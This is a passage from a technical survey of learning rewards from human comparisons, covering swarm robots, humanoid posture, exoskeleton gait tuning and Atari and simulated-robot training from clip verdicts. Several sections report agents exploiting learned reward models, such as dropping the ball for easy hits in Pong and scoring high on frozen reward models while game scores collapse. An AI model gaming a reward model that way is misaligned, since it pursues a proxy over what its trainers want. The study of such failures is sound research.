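= 1/2 + (z/2M) × (1 + ln(M/z))

Writing |z| inside the logarithm makes the formula work for negative z too. With M = 0.5 and z = 0.1, it gives 1/2 + 0.1 × (1 + ln 5) ≈ 0.76. A difference of 0.01 gives 0.55, which is close to chance, while 0.3 gives 0.95 and 0.5 or more gives 1. The curve is close to the one Wilson and colleagues use, which assumes normally distributed errors, but this one has only one parameter, M, which is in the same units as the utilities.

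### How the archive outweighs a mistake

Before the first verdict, the program treats all sets of weights as equally likely. After t verdicts, the probability of a set w is proportional to

P₁(w) × P₂(w) × … × P_t(w)

where P₁(w) is the probability that the formula gives to the first verdict if w is what the trainer really values, and so on. This is the *posterior* distribution, meaning what the program believes once it has taken the verdicts into account. Every stored verdict keeps its factor in the product.

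Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, and they start out equally likely. For every pair of episodes, the correct set scores the better episode 0.1 higher than the other, and the rival set scores it 0.1 lower. With M = 0.5, a correct verdict has probability 0.76 under the correct set and 0.24 under the rival, so it shifts the odds by a factor of about 3.2. Two correct verdicts make the odds about 10 to 1 in favour of the correct set. If the third verdict is wrong, the odds fall back to 3.2 to 1, and a correct fourth verdict restores them to 10 to 1. Verdicts on clearer comparisons shift the odds more. If the margins were 0.3, each verdict would shift them by a factor of about 20.

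The program cannot recover from every mistake, however. If the trainer errs on a pair that differs by M or more, the correct weights get a factor of 0, and no later verdict can restore them. M therefore has to be larger than any difference the trainer is likely to misjudge.

In practice the program tracks a random sample of sets of weights (50,000 in the physical test), which can run short of good candidates as verdicts accumulate. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour and colleagues used a version that never refreshed its sample. On a simulated five-by-five grid, a quarter of 41 runs had still not learned to reach the goal after 60 verdicts. The researchers attributed the failures to the sample but also suspected the simulated trainer, which preferred whichever episode reached the goal sooner and gave no credit for staying there. Interactive Bayesian Policy Search can draw new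 sets of weights when too few of the old ones remain likely.

The program can also average the selection score directly over the sample, so it does not need the shortcuts that APRIL used to choose the next episode. To find a policy with a high score, the program plans with a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. This removes PPL's long hours of unwatched driving, but somebody has to supply the table or collect the data for it.

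### Training an e-puck and a Nao

The first physical test used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It had to drive up to another robot that stood still with its lights on, as a step towards swarm robots that dock with one another. Akrour and colleagues divided what the camera could see into 16 states, one for each combination of five distances and three directions, plus one for "nothing in sight". The robot could stay put, move forward, move back, turn left or turn right. A policy picks one of these five actions for each state, so there are about 150 billion possible policies.

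For each query, the robot ran for 80 time steps. The trainer then triggered its front sensors to answer "better than the best so far" or its back sensors to answer "worse", and put it back at the start. In the *On-board* version, the trainer could also trigger the side sensors to answer "neither". The program stored "neither" as two opposite verdicts, which together favour weights that give the two episodes equal utility.

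In all five runs, the robot had a goal-reaching policy after five verdicts. In one run, the trainer made a mistake at the third verdict. The weight for "nothing in sight" rose above all the others and the next policy performed poorly, but the program recovered after the fourth verdict. Average performance also dipped at the sixth step, and according to the logs, the trainer in one run had preferred an episode with much less time at the goal. The dip came too late to be caused by the first mistake, so there may have been a second one.

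The docking task took five verdicts, a third of what APRIL needed on the mountain car, but Akrour and colleagues call it easy. They had designed the 16 states by hand and given the program its table of actions and outcomes. They were also the trainers, and they made mistakes even though they knew how the program worked and what the robot was supposed to do, so people without that knowledge might make more.

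Schoenauer and colleagues trained a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, to reach a given posture, such as a raised hand. This time the program estimated its table from 1,000 random trials of single actions. Every episode was ten actions long, with three actions to choose from at each step. With 13 states, the robot could reach the target in five actions, and training took 10 verdicts. With 20 states, it needed all ten actions, so a single wrong one meant failure, and training took 24 verdicts. Both figures are averages over five runs. Each run took about ten minutes of computation, which supports the researchers' claim that a person could teach the robot a simple movement in minutes.

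### Fewer verdicts but longer episodes

Schoenauer and colleagues also compared their results with those of Wilson and colleagues on two simulated tasks. In cartpole, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. In the bicycle task, it has to ride without falling over. Simulated trainers gave all the verdicts.

| | Schoenauer and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: verdicts needed | 2 | About 15 |
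| Cartpole: steps in each episode or clip | Up to 3,000 | 10 or 20 |
| Cartpole: steps watched in total | Up to 9,000 | 300 to 600 |
| Bicycle: verdicts needed | 15 | About 20 |
| Bicycle: steps in each episode or clip | Up to 30,000 | 300 |
| Bicycle: steps watched in total | Up to 480,000 | About 12,000 |

Programming by Feedback needs fewer verdicts on both tasks, but a person would probably have to watch far more. Wilson and colleagues say that 300 steps on the bicycle are a few seconds of riding, so a complete ride of 30,000 steps lasts several minutes. That single ride is longer than all the clips their trainer would see. The totals for whole episodes are upper limits, because riders who fall usually fall within 300 steps, and the trainer can stop watching then.

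Wilson and colleagues also limited the rider to five fixed actions, while Schoenauer and colleagues let the rider turn the handlebars and lean by any amount, which makes the task harder. Schoenauer and colleagues credit their lower count to learning the utility of episodes instead of the policy itself, which left about a fifth as many numbers to estimate.

It is also unclear how reliable their simulated trainer was on the bicycle. They call the M = 1 setting "low noise", but they define a higher M as a less competent trainer, and 1 was the highest value they used.

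### The effect of distrust

In another five-by-five grid, the agent starts in the centre and has to reach one corner and stay there. That corner has utility 1, and utility halves with every step away from it, down to 1/256 in the opposite corner. Half of all moves fail and leave the agent where it was. Each episode lasts 300 steps, and the researchers averaged each result over 21 runs.

The simulated trainer followed the threshold model with a true limit M of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The agent did not know this limit and assumed one of the same three values, never lower than the true one. An agent that assumes a limit higher than the true one treats the trainer as less reliable than it is.

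The trainer's reliability affected learning more than the agent's assumption did. An agent that wrongly assumed a limit of 1 for a trainer whose true limit was 0.25 still learned faster than an agent that correctly assumed a limit of 0.5 for its trainer. But when the agent distrusted the first trainer by assuming 1 instead of 0.25, that trainer made more mistakes, even though it followed the same rule in both cases.

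The difference came from the agent's questions. When two sets of weights disagree by 0.1 in each direction, as before, one correct verdict shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 7.6 if the agent assumes a limit of 0.25, but only about 2 if it assumes 1. With a limit of 1, the agent needs three verdicts to learn as much, and meanwhile it keeps showing episodes that stay far from the goal. At that distance, a square may be worth 1/64 and its neighbour 1/128, so the two episodes in a comparison have almost the same utility. The trainer makes the most mistakes on such pairs, which slows the agent down further and leads to more poor questions.

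The reverse happens when an agent trusts a reliable trainer. The agent soon spends substantial time near the goal, the differences between episodes grow, and the trainer's error rate falls. This makes the first few verdicts especially important. Schoenauer and colleagues conclude that the computer should trust the trainer only to a limited extent, but that too much distrust will cause mistakes.

The evidence for this is narrow. Schoenauer and colleagues write that distrust raised the number of mistakes however competent the trainer was, but they plot error rates for this comparison only with the most reliable trainer. They also didn't test an agent that trusted its trainer too much, which could be worse than distrust because a mistake beyond the assumed limit permanently rules out the correct weights. The trainer was a program designed to make more mistakes on closely matched pairs, so the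 experiment could not show whether people do the same.

Later work suggests that they do. For *CLARIFY* (2025), people compared clips of simulated robots and could skip pairs they found unclear. They skipped fewer pairs, and agreed more often with the hidden reward, when the clips differed more. The researchers then tested two ways of choosing pairs on a walking task, with three runs of 100 verdicts each. People's verdicts were correct 87% of the time when the pairs were chosen because they were predicted to be clear, and 67% of the time when they were chosen because the predictions of several reward models differed most. The robots trained on the clearer pairs also walked better. But in a test with a simulated trainer, always choosing the clearest pairs gave worse results, probably because this selected pairs that were too similar to each other.

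*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) trains three agents at once and rewards two of them for behaving differently from the rest, provided they still do well according to the current reward model. The simulated trainer answers at random whenever two clips have nearly equal returns. On a walking task where "nearly equal" meant within 10%, the method reached a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for a strong method that trains a single agent. The two methods did about equally well with a trainer who never erred, which suggests that the advantage came from giving the trainer fewer close comparisons.

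## Exoskeletons: wearers compare one walk with the last

The people who trained the e-puck and the Nao watched their robots from outside. A powered exoskeleton is a robot whose wearer can judge a walk by how it felt. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used such judgements to tune Atalante, an exoskeleton that Wandercraft makes for people with impaired or paralysed legs. Twelve motorised joints move the legs, and the wearer does not need crutches.

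Their method, CoSpar, looks for the *gait*, or way of walking, that a particular wearer likes best. It searches a library of stable gaits that engineers compute in advance, so it does not have to teach the machine to balance. Each gait is in effect a finished policy, and each walk is an episode.

### Why comfort has no formula

Engineers often choose gaits that use little energy for the distance covered, but Tucker and colleagues knew of no established link between such measures and comfort. Other researchers measure how much energy the wearer burns. Tucker and colleagues recorded this too, but it did not reveal preferences, because Atalante can walk without any effort from the wearer.

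Energy use is a poor guide to wearers' preferences even when they use their own muscles. In Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues' *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026), 11 people walked in a hip exoskeleton and adjusted four timings of its push with a thumbstick until they were satisfied. The timings they chose differed by up to 22.5% of a stride between people. Moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the energy a person used, so measuring energy could not have identified their choices precisely.

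In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) looked for a formula that would match choices wearers had already made. They fitted a standard balance formula from robotics to the choices of five Atalante wearers and used it to predict those of a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. The predictions were between 62.5% and 100% correct for five of the wearers, but only 12.5% correct for the other. That person's choices all agreed with a different formula, which favours keeping the body's centre of mass close to the point where the foot presses on the ground. The researchers concluded that probably no single measure fits everyone.

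Only the wearer can tell whether a walk is comfortable, though an onlooker can see whether it is steady. The wearer also has to walk in every gait the program tries, so the program can't practice unwatched, unlike in PPL. A session in the six-person study took about two hours. Explanations and fitting the machine took half of that, which left time for a few dozen short walks.

### The previous walk as the reference

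In CoSpar, the wearer walks until they have an opinion, then says whether they liked this walk more or less than the last one, or that they have no preference. Tucker and colleagues chose this question because people had difficulty remembering more than two walks at once. In APRIL, the comparison is instead with the best attempt so far, which could be many attempts old.

As with APRIL, each verdict after the first requires only one new walk. In simulations with a fixed number of walks, learning was slowest when each comparison used a separate pair of walks. The method's weakness is that the previous walk may have been bad, so a gait that beats it may still be far from the best.

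The wearer can also suggest an improvement. In the first experiment, step length ranged from 8 to 18 cm, and the wearer could ask for steps that were longer or shorter, which meant a 2 cm change, or slightly longer or shorter, which meant 1 cm. If someone walking with 12 cm steps asks for slightly longer ones, the program stores "13 cm preferred to 12 cm" with the other comparisons. The program can give this comparison less weight because the wearer has not tried 13 cm. Suggestions helped in every simulation Tucker and colleagues ran.

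### Estimating utility with a Gaussian process

CoSpar assumes that similar gaits feel similar, so it uses a verdict on one gait to learn about neighbouring gaits too, whereas APRIL gave unvisited states no weight. CoSpar does this with a *Gaussian process*, which gives every gait an estimated utility and an uncertainty.

Before the first verdict, every gait has an estimate of 0 and the same uncertainty. The correlation between the utilities of two step lengths x and x′ is

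k(x, x′) = e^(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The *length scale* ℓ sets how fast the similarity falls. With the 3 cm used in the step-length experiment, the correlation is 0.95 for step lengths that differ by 1 cm, 0.61 for 3 cm and almost 0 for 10 cm.

The noise model assumes that the wearer's impression of a walk is its true utility plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. This gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((U(A) − U(B)) / (√2 σ))

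where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whose curve is much like the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. The program combines the stored verdicts into a posterior in the same way as Interactive Bayesian Policy Search.

Suppose the first verdict is that 14 cm steps feel better than 10 cm steps. If every utility starts with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.28 (the same proportion as in the experiment), the estimates become:

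| Step length | Estimated utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | −0.41 | 0.91 |
| 12 cm | 0 | 1.00 |
| 14 cm | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 15 cm | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 18 cm | 0.26 | 0.96 |

The highest of these estimates belongs to 15 cm, which the wearer has never tried. It is almost as close to 14 cm as possible but further from 10 cm, so the model expects it to be slightly better still. At 18 cm the evidence is weaker and the estimate falls back towards 0. All the uncertainties remain large after a single verdict. (With more verdicts an exact calculation becomes difficult, so CoSpar approximates the posterior with a normal distribution.)

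The program chooses the next walk by *Thompson sampling*, which means it draws one utility curve at random from the posterior and picks the gait where that curve is highest. Early on, the curves peak in many different places, so the wearer tries many kinds of gait. As verdicts accumulate, most of the curves peak in the same region, and the wearer spends more time in gaits they probably like. The method needs no separate bonus for novelty because a gait with an uncertain utility will sometimes have the highest value on the sampled curve.

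### Searching one line at a time

CoSpar updates its estimate for every gait in the library after each walk. With ten values for each of six parameters, the library would hold a million gaits, and the table of correlations between them would have a million rows and a million columns. Tucker and colleagues found the wait between walks inconvenient with four parameters and the calculation unworkable with five or more.

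Their second method, LineCoSpar, considers only a small part of the library at a time. It draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimate so far. It then updates the estimates only for evenly spaced points on that line and for gaits the wearer has already tried or suggested. If each line has ten points, the program considers at most 68 gaits at the thirtieth walk. After the wearer's verdict, it draws a new line through the gait that now has the highest estimate.

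A line usually runs diagonally, so several parameters change together. This suits walking, where someone who likes short steps may also like quick ones. In simulations with six parameters, LineCoSpar found good settings in about 20 walks when it also received suggestions. It replaced Φ with the logistic function, which worked better in tests.

Neither method tries to learn much about gaits the wearer dislikes. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) aims to map the wearer's preferences over all the tolerable gaits, to understand why people prefer some to others. Wearers compared each walk with the last and also rated it very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant the walk felt unsafe or so uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it. The program avoids a gait if a slightly optimistic estimate of its rating, the mean plus 0.45 standard deviations, still falls in that category.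 Among the rest, it looks for a gait whose verdict it cannot predict but which the wearer should find easy to judge.

### Did wearers prefer the chosen gaits?

All the volunteers in these tests could walk without help. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a related Gaussian-process method on a hip exoskeleton, but wearers compared two new settings each time.

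| Method | Wearers | Parameters | Walks before the test | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 | 1 | 20 | All three ranked three gaits in the predicted order |
| CoSpar | 1 | 2, for two different pairs | 20 per pair | The ranking agreed with the prediction for both pairs |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | 30 | Wearers preferred the chosen gait to a random one in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| ROIAL | 3 | 4 | 30 | Most labels were within one category of the prediction |
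| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 40 | Wearers preferred the chosen setting to a random one 90.7% of the time |

The CoSpar wearers ranked their three gaits without knowing which was which. Three people would all match the predicted order by luck only one time in 216. However, the gaits were those with the highest, average and lowest estimates, which should be easy to tell apart.

In the LineCoSpar and ROIAL experiments, the wearers were not told that the test had begun. Four of the six LineCoSpar wearers preferred the gait chosen by the search in all four of their comparisons, and a fifth did so in three. The sixth preferred it in only one, so the search seems to have failed for that person. ROIAL's result is less impressive than it looks because a prediction of "neutral" is within one category of every rating except "very bad", and the test left out gaits that the program predicted would be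 very bad.

A random setting is also easy to beat. Liu and colleagues found that wearers chose the optimised setting less often when the random one was similar to it. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* compared the optimised setting with stronger alternatives. One person with a powered prosthesis tried each setting for 23 seconds and ranked it against the one before, and the program combined these verdicts into scores. At the end, the person could switch freely between the optimised setting, a generic one and the one the search had started from, and liked the starting setting best. This is a single case with a different search method, but it shows that a long series of comparisons can lead away from what the wearer wants. The Atalante tests could not have detected this, because they did not include the starting gait or one that an expert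 had chosen.

There is less evidence on whether wearers give the same answer twice. Schäfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people tuned an ankle exoskeleton without seeing the numbers and reliably found their preferred setting. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) had volunteers label each setting acceptable, ambiguous or unacceptable and also compare it with the previous one. Anyone who preferred the setting they had given the lower label had to answer both questions again until their answers agreed. The analysis used only the final answers, so it cannot show how often people contradicted themselves at first.

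### Patients, practice and tiredness

Two people with complete motor paraplegia, who cannot move their legs, have trained Atalante this way. *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices* (Tucker, 2023) presents the work as a clinical demonstration, and *User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion* (Li, 2026) describes the sessions. Each person spent two hours with ROIAL and then two more with LineCoSpar. Their preferences looked similar after the first session, but the second led to different gaits, with one person taking 11 cm steps at 74 steps a minute and the other 13 cm steps at 80 a minute. Tucker and colleagues expect patients' preferences to differ from those of able-bodied people, but two patients are too few to show how.

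Preferences may also change with practice. The six LineCoSpar wearers had never used an exoskeleton, and each spent about an hour testing gaits. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study of another exoskeleton in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before their energy use stopped falling. If comfort develops as slowly, LineCoSpar's search ended while the wearers were still adapting. In the ROIAL experiment, step duration and the sideways tilt of the pelvis most influenced the verdicts of the two experienced wearers, while the forward tilt of the pelvis mattered most to the one beginner. With only three wearers, this difference could reflect taste rather than experience.

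Tiredness may change what a person wants as well as how carefully they answer. Baek and colleagues had six people lift weights with an elbow exoskeleton, sometimes after up to 30 lifts without its help. After those lifts, they tended to prefer stronger help that started earlier. But they always did the tired trials last, so practice could explain part of the change. Liu and colleagues tried to limit fatigue by giving people a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and keeping each day's session under two hours.

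CoSpar and LineCoSpar cannot represent such changes because they give each gait one fixed utility and count a verdict from the first walk as much as one from the last. If a wearer comes to like longer steps, the later verdicts contradict the earlier ones, and the program treats the contradiction as noise. Baek and colleagues' model handles some changes by adding the conditions, such as walking speed, to the Gaussian process. Two settings then have similar utilities only if both the settings and the conditions are similar. In their test with an ankle exoskeleton, six people walked at three speeds. With five settings per speed, the model estimated their preferences about as well as separate models for each speed would have with eight. In simulations where preferences at different speeds had little in common, sharing verdicts across speeds made the estimates worse.

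All these methods tune at most six numbers. A neural-network policy can have thousands, and *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) reports that few exoskeleton studies have used preferences to train policies with many parameters. The main obstacle it gives is that comparisons are hard to collect, because a person can't easily feel two kinds of assistance in exactly the same situation. By the second walk, the wearer's stride and posture may have changed.

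## Simulated robots and Atari games: short clips instead of whole episodes

Thirty walks are enough to tune six numbers, but a neural network that plays a video game from the screen needs thousands of verdicts, more than anyone could give on whole episodes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made such training practical by asking people about clips one or two seconds long.

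"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" builds on APRIL and Programming by Feedback, and takes the idea of comparing clips from Wilson and colleagues. The researchers could not restart their agents from a state of their choosing, so the two clips in a pair nearly always begin in different situations. The agents controlled eight simulated robots and played seven Atari games, and the trainers judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

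### A score for every step

The trainer watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The program discards pairs that the trainer declines and stores a tie as half a vote for each clip.

The reward model is a neural network r̂ that scores a single step from what the agent observed and did. Adding up the scores gives a total for the clip:

R(A) = r̂(o₁, a₁) + r̂(o₂, a₂) + … + r̂(oₖ, aₖ)

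The program uses this total as the clip's utility in the Bradley–Terry model and fits the network to the recorded verdicts.

Suppose a trainer compares two 25-step clips of Pong, a table-tennis game, and the model gives each step of clip A a score of 0.04 and each step of clip B a score of 0. The totals are 1 and 0, so the model expects the trainer to choose A with probability 0.73. If the trainer chooses A, the fitting procedure raises the score of every step in A and lowers the score of every step in B, in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. One verdict can't show which steps led the trainer to choose A. But the ball bounces off the side wall in both chosen and rejected clips, so over many verdicts the increases and decreases for those steps roughly cancel. Steps in which the ball passes the opponent's paddle appear mostly in chosen clips, so their scores rise.

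People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the trainer answers at random. This changes the Bradley–Terry probability P to 0.9P + 0.05. If the totals differ by 10 and the trainer picks the worse clip, the plain formula gives a penalty of 10 and a push of almost 1 on each step. With the allowance, the penalty is 3 and the push is less than 0.001, so the verdict has almost no effect on the model. The threshold model in Programming by Feedback did not allow for this kind of mistake.

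To choose queries, the program fits an *ensemble* of reward models, usually three, each to a different random sample of the verdicts. It draws many candidate pairs from the agent's latest behaviour and shows the trainer those on which the models' predictions differ most. If the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, at least one prediction will be far off whichever clip the trainer picks. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks random queries worked better.

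The agent keeps practising while the trainer judges clips and the program refits the three models to the verdicts received so far. Its reward is the average of the three models' outputs.

### Labels, hours and a backflip

Most of the trainers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They needed three to five seconds to answer each query, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

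| Task | Human verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear progress on most games, but no agent got past the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg by a two-legged robot | 800 | The robot moved forward on one leg |
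| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | The car stayed almost exactly level for much of the episode |

The backflip and the one-legged run each took less than an hour of human time. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 verdicts cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

A simulated trainer that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward also judged clips from the robot and Atari tasks. On the robot tasks, human verdicts were between 50% and 100% as useful as simulated ones. On most Atari games, human verdicts did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. The contractors' mistakes, disagreements with each other and uneven working hours probably explain part of the gap.

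People did better than the program on two tasks. The contractors preferred clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and this guided the robot better than the bonus for staying upright in the original reward. In the racing game Enduro, the score rises when the car passes another, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance. The contractors gave credit for getting closer to passing, so the agent could learn before it had passed any cars. But each of the results from human feedback comes from a single run.

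The comparison also made the contractors' job easier, because their instructions described good behaviour on each task, such as moving the middle of the robot to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. Such instructions are close to a reward function in words. The backflip is better evidence that the method works where nobody has a formula for the reward, though the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by eye.

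### What clips gain and lose

Short clips let a person give more verdicts per hour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues recorded an expert playing Q*bert for about 17 minutes per game. Comparing two such games would take more than half an hour. In that time, a person could judge about 420 pairs of clips at the 750 verdicts an hour they assumed for their trainers.

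Credit assignment is also easier. An expert's game of Q*bert has about 15,000 steps that might explain a verdict, and a clip has 25.

Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames on the robot tasks, with 700 simulated verdicts, and the agents did much worse on several than with clips. The model learned more per verdict from longer clips, but less per frame. Cutting clips below a second or two did not save human time, because trainers needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. Beyond that, the time per verdict grew roughly in proportion to clip length, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

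Even so, a second or two can be too little context. The researchers suspected that this was the problem in Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing. The contractors were instructed to judge only what they saw and ignore how the agent had got into that situation, so a clever recovery and an easy stretch could earn the same verdict.

Delayed consequences are harder to handle. When Ibarz and colleagues had people judge Pong and Breakout, the trainers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. A clip can show a hit but may end before the point it leads to. The reward model came to give hits such a high reward that an agent could get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

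A comparison also doesn't record how much better one clip is than the other. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 get the same verdict against a clip worth 10. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air, and surfacing with a full load of divers earns a large reward. The agents never learned to surface. They earned steady points by staying down and shooting, and the verdicts did not show how much more the divers were worth.

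Some qualities of a robot's behaviour can't be seen in a short clip. A robot that carries a glass of water in circles and never reaches the table could look excellent in every two-second clip, but a trainer who watched the whole episode would reject it. The reward model can learn to penalise circling only if it is detectable from single steps, for example because the observations include the distance to the table.

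### Demonstrations and a frozen reward model

An agent that plays at random may never do anything worth judging. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration, Ibarz and colleagues found no progress from verdicts alone. They therefore had an expert record three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, which the agent imitated before the first query. In some runs, the program also produced 1,000 verdicts without asking anyone, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

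The full schedule had 6,800 verdicts, which took about nine hours of work. Shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. With about 1,000 verdicts, the agents did better than imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given result.

Most runs used a simulated trainer. The table gives average scores for six of the games with the full schedule and the simulated trainer's verdicts. The agents in the last column had the demonstrations and also saw the game's reward at every step, which gave them far more information.

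| Game | Expert | Trained on verdicts | Trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents outplayed the expert in Pong and Enduro, which they could not have done by imitating the expert perfectly. But even with demonstrations and 6,800 correct verdicts, they remained far behind the expert in Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. Agents trained on the game's own reward did not catch up in those two games either, so the verdicts were only part of the reason for the gap.

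Human trainers did about as well as the simulated one in most games, but better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game they also marked down clips in which the character died, although dying loses no points, and the agent became passive. Rewarding progress had helped in Enduro a year earlier, but when some trainers tried to steer exploration by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful, the agent got stuck repeating those movements.

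Ibarz and colleagues then tested training without new verdicts. They froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not significantly improve the result in any game, though a finished model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their scores from the reward model kept rising while their game scores collapsed.

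The frozen models were fairly accurate over 1,000 steps but less so over 25, and an agent could exploit rewards that were slightly mistimed. During normal training, the trainer soon sees clips of such behaviour and marks them down. The researchers saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models, though game scores sometimes dipped temporarily during normal training too. Christiano and colleagues had run into the same problem when they collected all the verdicts at the start. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies.

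### Rescoring stored experience

Atari agents practise for tens of millions of steps, which physical robots cannot do. Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that train on recent behaviour and then discard it, because these work well when the reward keeps changing. Other algorithms keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly, so they need much less practice, but each stored step keeps the score it got from an old reward model.

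*PEBBLE* (2021) combined the two by rescoring the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes. One update goes as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores each step with its score from the current reward model.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the buffer, and the trainer judges them.
3. The program adds the verdicts to the archive and refits the reward model.
4. The new model rescores every step in the buffer.
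5. The learning algorithm draws random batches of steps from the buffer and improves the policy.

Suppose a walking robot has found that it can move fast by lunging. The reward model gives each step in a lunge 0.6 and each step in a steady stride 0.4. The trainer then prefers several clips of steady walking to clips of lunging, and the refitted model gives lunging steps 0.1 and steady ones 0.5. Without rescoring (the fourth step), the buffer would contain thousands of old lunges marked 0.6 alongside new ones marked 0.1, and the robot would go on learning from both. Rescoring turns every stored lunge into a bad example, so the robot can learn to avoid lunging without doing it again.

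The archive of the swarm robots kept old verdicts usable when the program's way of describing episodes changed. Here the program also reuses behaviour that nobody judged. Ibarz and colleagues had already done something similar in 2018 by storing steps without scores and computing each score when the learning algorithm needed it.

*PEBBLE* also changed the start of training. An untrained robot mostly twitches or falls over, and clips of it look much alike. The robot therefore first practises without a trainer, trying to reach as many different states as possible, so that the first queries show behaviour worth comparing. People then taught simulated robots new behaviours with 50 to 200 queries each, far fewer than the 800 to 1,300 that Christiano and colleagues had needed for theirs.

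### Old verdicts and repetitive queries

Rescoring keeps the experience up to date, but it does not make old verdicts more relevant. Early in training, a trainer may compare a robot that falls forwards with one that falls backwards. That verdict is still true once the robot can walk, but it does not help the model score a long stride against a short one, so the model has to extrapolate from falls.

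Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the usual ways of choosing queries made this worse. In a simple task, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. Whether the program chose clips from the buffer at random or because the reward models disagreed about them, many showed places the agent no longer went. Verdicts on those clips improved the reward model in general, but not for the places the agent now went.

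Their method, QPA, draws queries only from recent episodes, usually the last ten. Half the steps in each training batch also come from those episodes, so the agent trains more on the behaviour covered by the newest verdicts. With a simulated trainer and equal numbers of verdicts, QPA did better than *PEBBLE* on all six movement tasks tested. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer.

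QPA also cuts each judged pair of clips into 20 pairs of shorter pieces and gives each new pair the original verdict. This produces more training data from a small archive, but it assumes that the better clip was better throughout. If a clip won because of its last half second, many of the shorter pairs will have misleading labels.

In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, the program refitted the model to only the latest 3,000 verdicts. This gives new verdicts more weight, but the model may no longer give low scores to some behaviour that the trainer rejected earlier.

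Drawing clips from recent behaviour also has a drawback. As a single agent gets better at scoring well on the current reward model, its episodes become more alike, and so do the clips. The trainer finds them harder to tell apart, makes more mistakes, and never sees behaviour the agent has not tried. Driss and colleagues showed how an agent can get stuck this way. In a navigation task, four early verdicts led the reward model to favour the upper left of the map, although the goal was at the upper right. After 20 verdicts, a QPA agent was still going to the upper left.

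PB² avoids this by training three agents at once. A separate network, the *discriminator*, learns to identify each agent from its behaviour. The first agent only maximises the reward model's output. The other two get a bonus when the discriminator recognises them easily, but only while their return is at least about 90% of the first agent's. The easiest way to get the bonus is to do the task differently. In the navigation task, one of the agents found a path to the goal.

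After each round of verdicts, the two explorers copy the first agent's networks, and the program switches off their bonus for about 5,000 steps. The pause gives them time to adapt to the new reward model before they separate again.

The benefit depends on the number of verdicts. In one navigation task, PB² averaged a return of −211 after four verdicts, compared with −406 for QPA. After ten verdicts, QPA was slightly ahead. In a maze, PB² was the worst of four methods after eight verdicts and the best after 20. Each figure is an average over five runs, which varied a good deal, and no people took part. PB² also needs computing power for three agents, which Driss and colleagues consider a reasonable trade-off when human time is the scarce resource.

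### Simulated trainers with human faults

Comparing two methods takes dozens of training runs, and few researchers can pay people to judge them all, so most used a simulated trainer that never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with six simulated trainers, five of which imitate a human habit.

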